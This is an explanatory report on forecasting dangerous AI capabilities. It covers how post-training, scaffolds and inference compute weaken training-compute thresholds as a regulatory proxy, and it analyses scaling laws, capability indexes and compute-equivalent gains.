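# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities when post-training adds more than scale

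## Why training compute became the measure of what a model can do

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. From about 2020, researchers used training compute to forecast how good the next language models would be. Governments then used it to pick out models for special oversight. A 2023 US executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act set one at 10^25. The number of operations served as a proxy for whether a model could help someone do serious harm, which is much harder to measure.

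How well it does that job depends on where a model's abilities come from, and training compute covers only part of the story.

### From raw text to a working bug-finder

To test whether a model can find software flaws, a tester might give it the source code of a program that opens image files. One line copies data into a block of memory without checking that the data fits, so an attacker with the right malformed image could crash the program or take it over. The tester wants to know whether the model can find that line and build that image.

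Its developer began with pretraining. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training software runs it through trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and at each step adjusts the weights to make the true next token slightly more probable. Much of the text is code, and some of it is security bulletins about this sort of memory error. The result is a base model, which can continue a source file very plausibly. But if asked where the flaw is, it may well continue with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

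Post-training is all training after pretraining that changes the weights. The developer might fine-tune the model on good bug reports and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts thousands of problems, a program checks whether each attempt succeeded (for example, whether an image crashed the software), and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more frequent. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that, roughly, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge.

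That surrounding software is called the scaffold, or harness. In the bug hunt, it might let the model run the image program, read the crash log, keep notes and try again for hours. All this uses inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. The tester can increase it by allowing longer written reasoning or by running fifty attempts and keeping the best. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points to o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, whose scores on a hard mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute per problem. Inference compute does not count toward the training total. Fine-tuning, tools, prompting, scaffolds and choosing among several answers are together called post-training enhancements.

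A test score measures a model in a particular set-up. Suppose a model finds a software flaw in 10% of attempts when the tester only pastes in the code. Given a debugger and an afternoon to work, the same model, with no retraining, finds it in 60%. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the same model could do with better prompting, tools, fine-tuning or inference compute. OpenAI tried to close that gap before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes how staff fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, using the company's own training tools, and concluded that even then it did not reach the "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattack.

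### Counting the operations

For pretraining the count is easy. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) go into predicting the token, and about four into calculating how to correct the weights. Training a model with 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

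*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest early defence of compute as a regulatory measure, estimates that one Nvidia A100 running at full capacity for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, the example model would need about 47,000 chip-weeks, or 4,700 chips for ten weeks. In practice it would need rather more, because no real run uses its chips at full capacity throughout.

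Nothing in the formula refers to the quality of the text, the design of the network or anything the developer does after pretraining.

### Loss, and the law that predicts it

Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka explains that it is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the test text is three tokens of code, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their mean, 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, which means the model was on average about as unsure as if it were choosing evenly between slightly more than two tokens. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity. It describes only the base model, and Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring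 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later.

Loss became so useful because it is so regular. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that it falls along a power law as parameters, data or compute grow, so long as the other ingredients are not the bottleneck. With a floor added, the law for compute has this form:

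L(C) = E + A·C^(-α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. The constant A sets the size of the removable part, and the small positive number α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows.

E exists because text is partly unpredictable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that even a perfect language model would therefore have a loss above zero. For example, no model can foresee what a programmer will name a variable. Researchers can only estimate E from a fit. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts it at about 0.317 per byte of recent text, while the best base model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334. If that estimate is roughly right, the gap between a strong open model and a perfect predictor is only about 5% of the model's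 loss, so differences that look trivial on a chart may matter a good deal.

The small exponent makes lowering the loss expensive. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would multiply the removable part of the loss by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving that part would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same general point, that huge increases in compute can produce only modest reductions in loss, and adds that the law is a local empirical fit, not a theorem. Developers paid for the compute anyway because models with slightly lower loss repeatedly proved much more useful.

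### From compute to danger

Forecasters and lawmakers wanted to know about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could substantially help to cause harm on a large scale. The usual list has three areas. The first is cyberattack, which covers the bug-finding model. The second is biological or chemical weapons, where the worry is that a model could guide someone with little training through the hard steps. The third is automated AI research, because AI that builds better AI could improve too quickly for people to oversee. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, persuasion and autonomous action.

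Judging a model's danger from its training compute takes three inferences, from compute to loss, from loss to ability, and from ability to danger. Heim and Koessler set out this chain and conceded that none of the three correlations is perfect. The correlations also differ greatly in strength.

The step from compute to loss was well supported. The best evidence is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods it planned to use for GPT-4, the smallest with about one ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a curve of the form above to their losses. Shortly after the big run began, and without looking at any partial results from it, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was highly accurate. But the curve depends on the training methods. A developer with a better algorithm or cleaner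 data gets a different curve, so two companies that use equal compute need not end up with equal loss.

Much of the inference from lower loss to greater ability rested on experience and hope. In a discussion of GPT-4.5 quoted on the notes page *GPT 4.5*, a speaker describes lower test loss as bringing greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". People who have watched this happen over several generations of models are reporting something real, but their experience doesn't provide a formula for converting a loss into a success rate at finding bugs. Heim and Koessler noted that larger models did worse on some tasks, at least for a while, and that ability seemed to jump on others.

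Some jumps in capability come from multiplying success rates across steps. Suppose a working exploit takes ten steps and every one must be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 60%. A smooth improvement in the underlying skill can therefore sharply increase the rate of working exploits, which is what a security agency worries about.

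Deciding how dangerous a capability was mostly required judgement. Many capabilities are dual-use. For example, a model that finds a flaw in an image program can help a maintainer fix it or a criminal exploit it. Koessler and colleagues noted that risk also depends on other factors, including how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared. They considered direct estimates of risk still highly unreliable, so they recommended that companies rely mainly on capability tests.

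### Why regulators chose it anyway

Training compute appealed to regulators mainly because it can be known before there is a model to test. Developers work out the total before they reserve thousands of chips for months, so a regulator can ask them for it in advance. Heim and Koessler add that an outside party such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data, and that a developer who trains with less compute to escape the rules will generally get a weaker model.

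Measuring compute also identifies rich developers. By the same paper's estimate, which assumes cheap chip rental, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding salaries and experiments. Few organisations could pay that, so a compute threshold did not affect universities and small firms. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes how nearly every major regulation, in force or in draft, came to depend on the belief that pretraining scale drives capability. As long as that belief held, governments could roughly anticipate new capabilities by watching a handful of companies.

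Heim and Koessler proposed training compute only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, though some of its users wanted much more from it. They advised counting pretraining compute alone because researchers had fitted the scaling laws to it, fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much, and developers fine-tune so often that constant recounting would be a nuisance. Yet their paper also cites estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The paper reports that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so these gains equal one to two years of scaling, and almost none of that would appear in the count. Heim and Koessler argued that capability tests should detect these gains. They accepted that pretraining might one day matter less to a model's final abilities, but expected any such change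 to be gradual.

### Same compute, different abilities

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores for about 7,000 versions of language models and found that models with similar pretraining compute scored very differently. Compute predicted the ceiling, meaning the best score anyone had reached after post-training, better than it predicted individual models' scores. The ceiling stayed fairly steady over time on four of six benchmarks but kept rising in mathematics. Base models already scored close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. Finding a software flaw is probably more like mathematics than like recalling knowledge, since it takes many steps and a machine can check the answer.

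Loss does not solve the forecaster's problem either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, using figures OpenAI published in November 2026, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining despite being almost three years apart. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimated that OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then began falling about seven times faster. Three years at the slower rate lowers perplexity by around 6%.

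In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that other techniques are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Even if that is right, harnessing can add a great deal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability built from many benchmarks. With base-model loss held equal, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, about half the rate at which the best open models were improving overall. OpenAI's o3 is a well-known case of a much stronger model built on an existing base, which Forethought takes to be GPT-4o.

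Two developers could each use 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and reach the same loss, yet produce models with different capabilities. Given a program that reads images, one model might write a plausible paragraph about memory safety, while the other runs the program all night and finds an image that crashes it. Training compute, the measure that forecasts and laws adopted, would be the same for both models.

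## How much recent progress came from post-training

If two models with equal training compute can differ so much, a forecaster needs to know how much of the progress since 2024 came from outside pretraining. This requires measuring both what finished models can do and how good their base models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, publishes measurements of finished models. OpenAI published measurements of its own base models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

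OpenAI's finished models improved a great deal from 2023 to late 2025 while its base models barely improved, which supports the premise that post-training adds more than scale. The data for Anthropic support it less well. Progress in pretraining sped up again in 2026, and researchers disagree about why.

### How Epoch builds the index

Benchmarks wear out. Once every new model scores 95% on a test, the test can no longer separate them, and hardly any model has taken every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round both problems with item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The notes page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and benchmarks on one scale, so Epoch can estimate a model's ability from whichever benchmarks it has taken. In the standard form of the theory, a model's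 expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(C - D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Software adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. For example, if D is 140 and a is 0.1, the predicted score is 27% for a model with a C of 130, 50% for a C of 140 and 73% for a C of 150.

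The index's scale is arbitrary, so a ten-point gain doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of usefulness, let alone danger. Epoch's table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no margin of error, evidently because those two models fix the scale. The other scores are estimates, with 90% intervals about three points wide for OpenAI's o3 and nine for the original GPT-4. When the index accelerates, one can safely conclude only that scores on the available benchmarks are rising faster than before.

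Anthropic runs its own version, the AECI. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so the two indexes can disagree. For instance, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch's index and 169.9 on Anthropic's.

### Two estimates of the speed-up

Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out long working before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning trend runs from GPT-4 at 126.2 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 at 137.6 in February 2025. The reasoning trend runs from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026.

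In a separate analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the pace of progress rose by 90% starting in April 2024, five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use a reasoning model. In the other estimate, the pace more than doubled, starting later.

Much of the gap probably comes from how Epoch divided the data. The 14-against-6 comparison sorts models by type, while the 90% estimate ignores type and is based on where a single line through the best scores bends. Its table also goes back to late 2021, when Google's GLaM scored 109. From then until GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best score rose by nearly 8 points a year. Including those early models in the slow period would make that period look faster and the later speed-up look smaller.

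The April date is uncertain too. The fitted line can change slope but can't jump, so it may start the rise early to reach the high scores that came later. The table behind the 90% estimate also lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, while the other table lists the May version at 127.2 and the September version at 132.7. With so few record-setting models in a year, one dating discrepancy like this could plausibly move the change in slope by months. Epoch notes that the time horizon, a measure of task length from the evaluation group METR, also accelerated in 2024, but by 40% and from October.

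Both estimates compare models that differ in many ways, including their base models. Pairs with a shared base are better evidence for the effect of post-training. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B, one trained to reason at length, which scores 144.8, and one trained to answer directly, which scores 139.0. In both pairs the reasoning model leads by about six points, or roughly a year of progress at the old rate. Part of that lead comes from the extra compute reasoning models use at inference.

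### OpenAI's base models barely moved for almost three years

Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 base models on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. Because this code is private, a model is less likely to have memorised it from the web. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The loss then stayed nearly flat until GPT-5.2. Thezvi infers that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

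Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own curve and plotted both companies' losses against AECI scores. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, lists the numbers. This section shows them beside Epoch's public scores for the same models.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI (Anthropic) | ECI (Epoch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
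| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on Anthropic's index. They also differ by 18 points on Epoch's index, so the gap doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests. The similar losses support the common view that o3 was built on GPT-4o's base model or one very close to it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, and it is hard to see what else could explain most of it, apart from the longer reasoning that this training makes useful.

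By contrast, GPT-4.5 clearly had the best base model of the four but scored about ten points below o3. Ranking these models by pretraining loss would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

Ranking models by training compute is probably misleading in the same way. Epoch has argued that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published either total, so this is an estimate. If it is right, GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index with less training compute than GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6 and was released less than six months earlier. Epoch also expected later models to use more compute again, and attributed GPT-5's lower compute to a period when post-training was the cheaper way to improve models.

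Pretraining may have kept improving during the flat stretch. OpenAI charged far less for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, which suggests that it had learned to reach the same loss with a smaller or more efficient model. Such efficiency gains are advances in pretraining, and they make long reasoning and large reinforcement-learning runs affordable, but they don't appear in a chart of loss by release date. Raschka wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would settle the matter.

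The other is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss is 0.91, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model has the same total but an average of 0.958. An uncorrected chart would therefore understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The tokenizer change wouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, assuming they share a tokenizer.

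### Anthropic's curve looks different

Anthropic measured loss on its own code, so its figures run much lower than OpenAI's. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) relays Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves. The curve starts at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and reaches 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From there 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code | AECI |
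|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
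| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnets show the OpenAI pattern on a smaller scale. Their scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months while their loss didn't change. Similarly, two models from 2026, the internal model from August and Fable 5.2, have nearly equal losses, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher.

The 29-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 came with a large drop in loss, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the rise came from the better base model. Anthropic also tested Claude models in its best internal set-up, but OpenAI's models in their public set-up. It is therefore reasonable to compare Claude models with each other on this index, but comparisons with GPT models are biased in Claude's favor.

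Ivanov compared models with downloadable weights at equal base-model loss and attributed about half of the improvement to something other than lower loss. This estimate is probably a better guide to the industry as a whole than OpenAI's flat years.

### Pretraining sped up again in 2026

Cotra and Denain estimated the sevenfold acceleration for METR by fitting a line with one bend to OpenAI's losses. The line falls by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month, which they left out of the fit, had a loss of 0.732. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the unreleased model gives it about 48%.

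The factor of seven is a rough estimate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The baseline is also unusually slow. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch's tables date a year apart, and the 2026 pace is about twice that.

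METR adds that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it never stalled as OpenAI's did. Much of the apparent acceleration seems to depend on the unreleased models. Among released models, the loss fell by about 0.025 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. It fell by another 0.013 by Fable 5.2 in the autumn, a rate of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year. Among the three internal models, it fell by the same 0.013 between August and November, or about 0.05 a year. Mixing internal models with released ones is enough to steepen a curve, since a company has a model for some time before releasing it.

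Three explanations of OpenAI's bend are in circulation.

**AI is speeding up the research.** METR examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises this estimate and calculates from it a 1.7-fold boost from AI.

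If OpenAI's researchers had the same boost and nothing else changed, one would expect the loss to fall by about 0.04 a year, far less than 0.156. The boost would explain much more if the right baseline is the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The evidence behind the estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

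The null hypothesis in *gw's Shortform* (Gw, 2026) is that delayed work arrived all at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Gw infers that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. Outside estimates put large training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time for another between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came five or six months later.

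Thezvi reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on AI scaling, suspects the bend is a measurement artifact. Thezvi doubts this but grants that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Anthropic's curve, which comes from a different company and different code, shows a weaker bend. This makes it less likely that the bend is purely an artifact, though an artifact could still be exaggerating it in OpenAI's curve.

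The backlog is the best supported of the three explanations because it accounts for the flat years as well as the steep one, though AI may also have helped. If the gains came from a backlog, it will run out and the curve should flatten during 2027, but if AI has made research faster, the loss should keep falling quickly. Pachocki leans towards further gains. According to overfeed.news, he wrote that a similar avalanche of pretraining advances was conceivable as soon as 2027.

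### Why the index did not bend as well

METR found no break in the ECI or in its own capability index to match the apparent jump in OpenAI's base models, though the finished models might have been expected to improve just as abruptly. Three METR researchers offered a possible reason on 5 December, in a note that Techkoll describes as a hypothesis with less review than METR's usual work. Models differ in how much they gain from each extra token of reasoning, and neither index limits how much a model can write, so progress in using those tokens can raise scores even when the loss doesn't change.

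On this account, OpenAI's scores rose in 2024 and 2025 because its models learned to use long reasoning, and in 2026 because its base models improved. The scores kept rising at a similar rate while the cause changed, so extending a straight line on the index would be a poor way to predict where the next gains will come from.

The industry-wide trend line also hides differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) split the index by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread opened that year, and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate until late 2025, also about twofold. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Epoch's table is roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023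 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 a year up to Fable 5.

Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came simply from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted a year after OpenAI. Many observers had attributed the acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but nobody proposed that explanation for 2024, when agents were much weaker. The main difficulty for nostalgebraist's view is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points higher than the Sonnet released four months earlier. Anthropic had therefore begun this kind of training well before its progress accelerated. The training may not have been large-scale at that point, but outsiders have no figures to confirm this.

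Forecasts depend heavily on what caused a speed-up in progress. A company can adopt a new training method only once, so if the method doubles the rate of progress, progress continues at the faster rate but there is no reason to expect the rate to double again. If AI research assistants caused the speed-up, it could grow as they improve.

### Post-training, algorithms and data

People often conflate three claims about recent progress, each of which can be true without the others: that post-training contributed more than pretraining, that better methods contributed more than extra compute, and that better data contributed more than better model design.

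The claim that the gains came at the post-training stage holds for OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. For 2026 it is false, or at least nobody has shown it. Even for the earlier period, the credit can't be divided exactly between post-training and the base model, because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts and so needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. The same training applied to GPT-3.5 would not have produced o3.

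The claim about methods concerns how developers got their gains, at whatever stage of training. Kaplan makes a strong version of it. According to 机器之心, he holds that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability, so much so that pretraining loss reflects a model's ability far better than total training compute does. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Much of this progress came in pretraining, as the fall in Claude's loss from 0.279 to 0.237 shows. So even if algorithms have contributed more than compute, that gives no particular reason to think post-training has contributed more than pretraining.

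Post-training also uses compute, since every attempt in reinforcement learning requires operations. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But he argues that the total compute used in a single training run no longer tracks what the model can do.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim about data experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest text collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, and the latest draws on scrapes of the whole web, with a trained classifier to pick out useful pages. Because the training text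 varied, they couldn't compare the models by loss, so they scored each one on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data improved results as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and better model design as much as 3.7 times. A model trained on the 2025 text could match one trained on the 2019 text with about a twelfth of the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the combined gain, not counting any added hardware, is about 44-fold in six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

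Patel and Han are rightly cautious about extending this to frontier models. Their largest runs used a millionth of the EU's compute threshold. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they probably gain more from careful filtering than large ones do. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which tends to hurt performance.

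The comparison also understates the contribution of model design. Many of the best-known design improvements were meant to keep large runs stable or fit them into memory, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure how much they helped make runs of 10^25 FLOP possible. The experiment also did not test synthetic data, which is text that models write for training other models. If developers run short of good web text, further pretraining gains of this kind may depend on how well synthetic data can replace it.

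## Expressing a post-training gain as training compute

Patel and Han valued better data at 12 times the compute using an existing unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an enhancement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare enhancements that had been tested on different benchmarks. There is no obvious way to compare a ten-point gain on a mathematics exam with a five-point gain on a coding test, but researchers can estimate how much extra pretraining would have produced each.

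The unit suits forecasters because they already track compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a CEG of 10 equals about 20 months of growth. But the conversion depends heavily on the benchmark and the starting model.

### How the conversion works

The calculation takes four steps. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, s. Estimate the compute C' that a model without the enhancement would need to reach s. Then divide C' by C. If f(C) is the score that an unenhanced model gets from compute C, this becomes

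CEG = f^(-1)(s) / C

The inverse function f^(-1) maps a score to the compute that yields it. Davidson and colleagues specify that the models should be compute-optimal, so C is the smallest amount of compute that could have produced the score.

Suppose scores on a benchmark rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and a new tool lifts a model from 40 to 47. Seven points is 0.7 of a tenfold step, so the CEG is 10^0.7, or about 5. If scores on another benchmark rise by only 3.5 points per tenfold increase, the same seven-point gain equals two tenfold steps, and the CEG is 100. The second CEG is higher only because extra pretraining raises scores less on that benchmark.

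A high CEG can therefore mean that the enhancement is strong or that extra compute improves scores on the task only slightly. For real benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rises about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute for models above 10^24 FLOP. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard school competition problems, it rises about 17 points, with more noise. A seven-point gain would be equivalent to 3.8 times the compute on GPQA Diamond and 2.6 times on MATH Level 5.

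These figures assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, which can't continue as scores approach 100%. If scores instead follow an S-shaped curve that rises by 12 points per tenfold increase at its steepest, going from 50% to 57% is equivalent to using about 4 times the compute, while going from 90% to 97% is equivalent to using about 460 times.

### Five kinds of enhancement

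Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement outperformed a larger model without one, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the CEG. They ran no experiments of their own. They sorted the enhancements into five kinds, and the table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | CEG | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
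|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | Verification | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Cleaned scientific text | about 5 to over 67 | about 10% | unchanged |

Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a translation system. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. It showed no significant gain in translation, even though it could call a translation system, so its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on that task is about 1.

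Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. On school word problems, this improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters would have. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much training compute.

LATS is a scaffold in which a model tries several routes through a task, tests the results, reflects on its failures and continues from the most promising point. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at ten times GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 with LATS still beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but this result depends on which GPT-4 score is used. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos list four published scores for plain GPT-4, ranging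 from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, slightly below the highest of them.

In verification, a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem, a fine-tuned copy called the verifier rates each one, and the system submits the highest-rated solution. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with a verifier beat the 175-billion-parameter version without one. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times the inference compute of writing one.

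Minerva is an example of a gain from better data. Google made it by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical notation, much of which ordinary data cleaning strips out. On the hardest mathematics benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the plain 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

### The headline figure and the outliers

Epoch AI's web summary of the paper, also titled *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, leads with the same 5- to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler cited and puts the cost at less than 1% of the cost of the extra training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported the finding to governments as a gain of about five times.

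The "less than 1%" covers only the one-off compute, and Minerva's fine-tuning took about 10%. Inference can also take far more compute than before, which the CEG leaves out. How much this matters depends on the use. A company serving millions of users could hardly pay 200 times as much per answer, but someone who needs a single working exploit might. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times the inference compute to match a score. The token counts given for one GPQA Diamond score, 1.6 million against 111,000, imply about 14 times.

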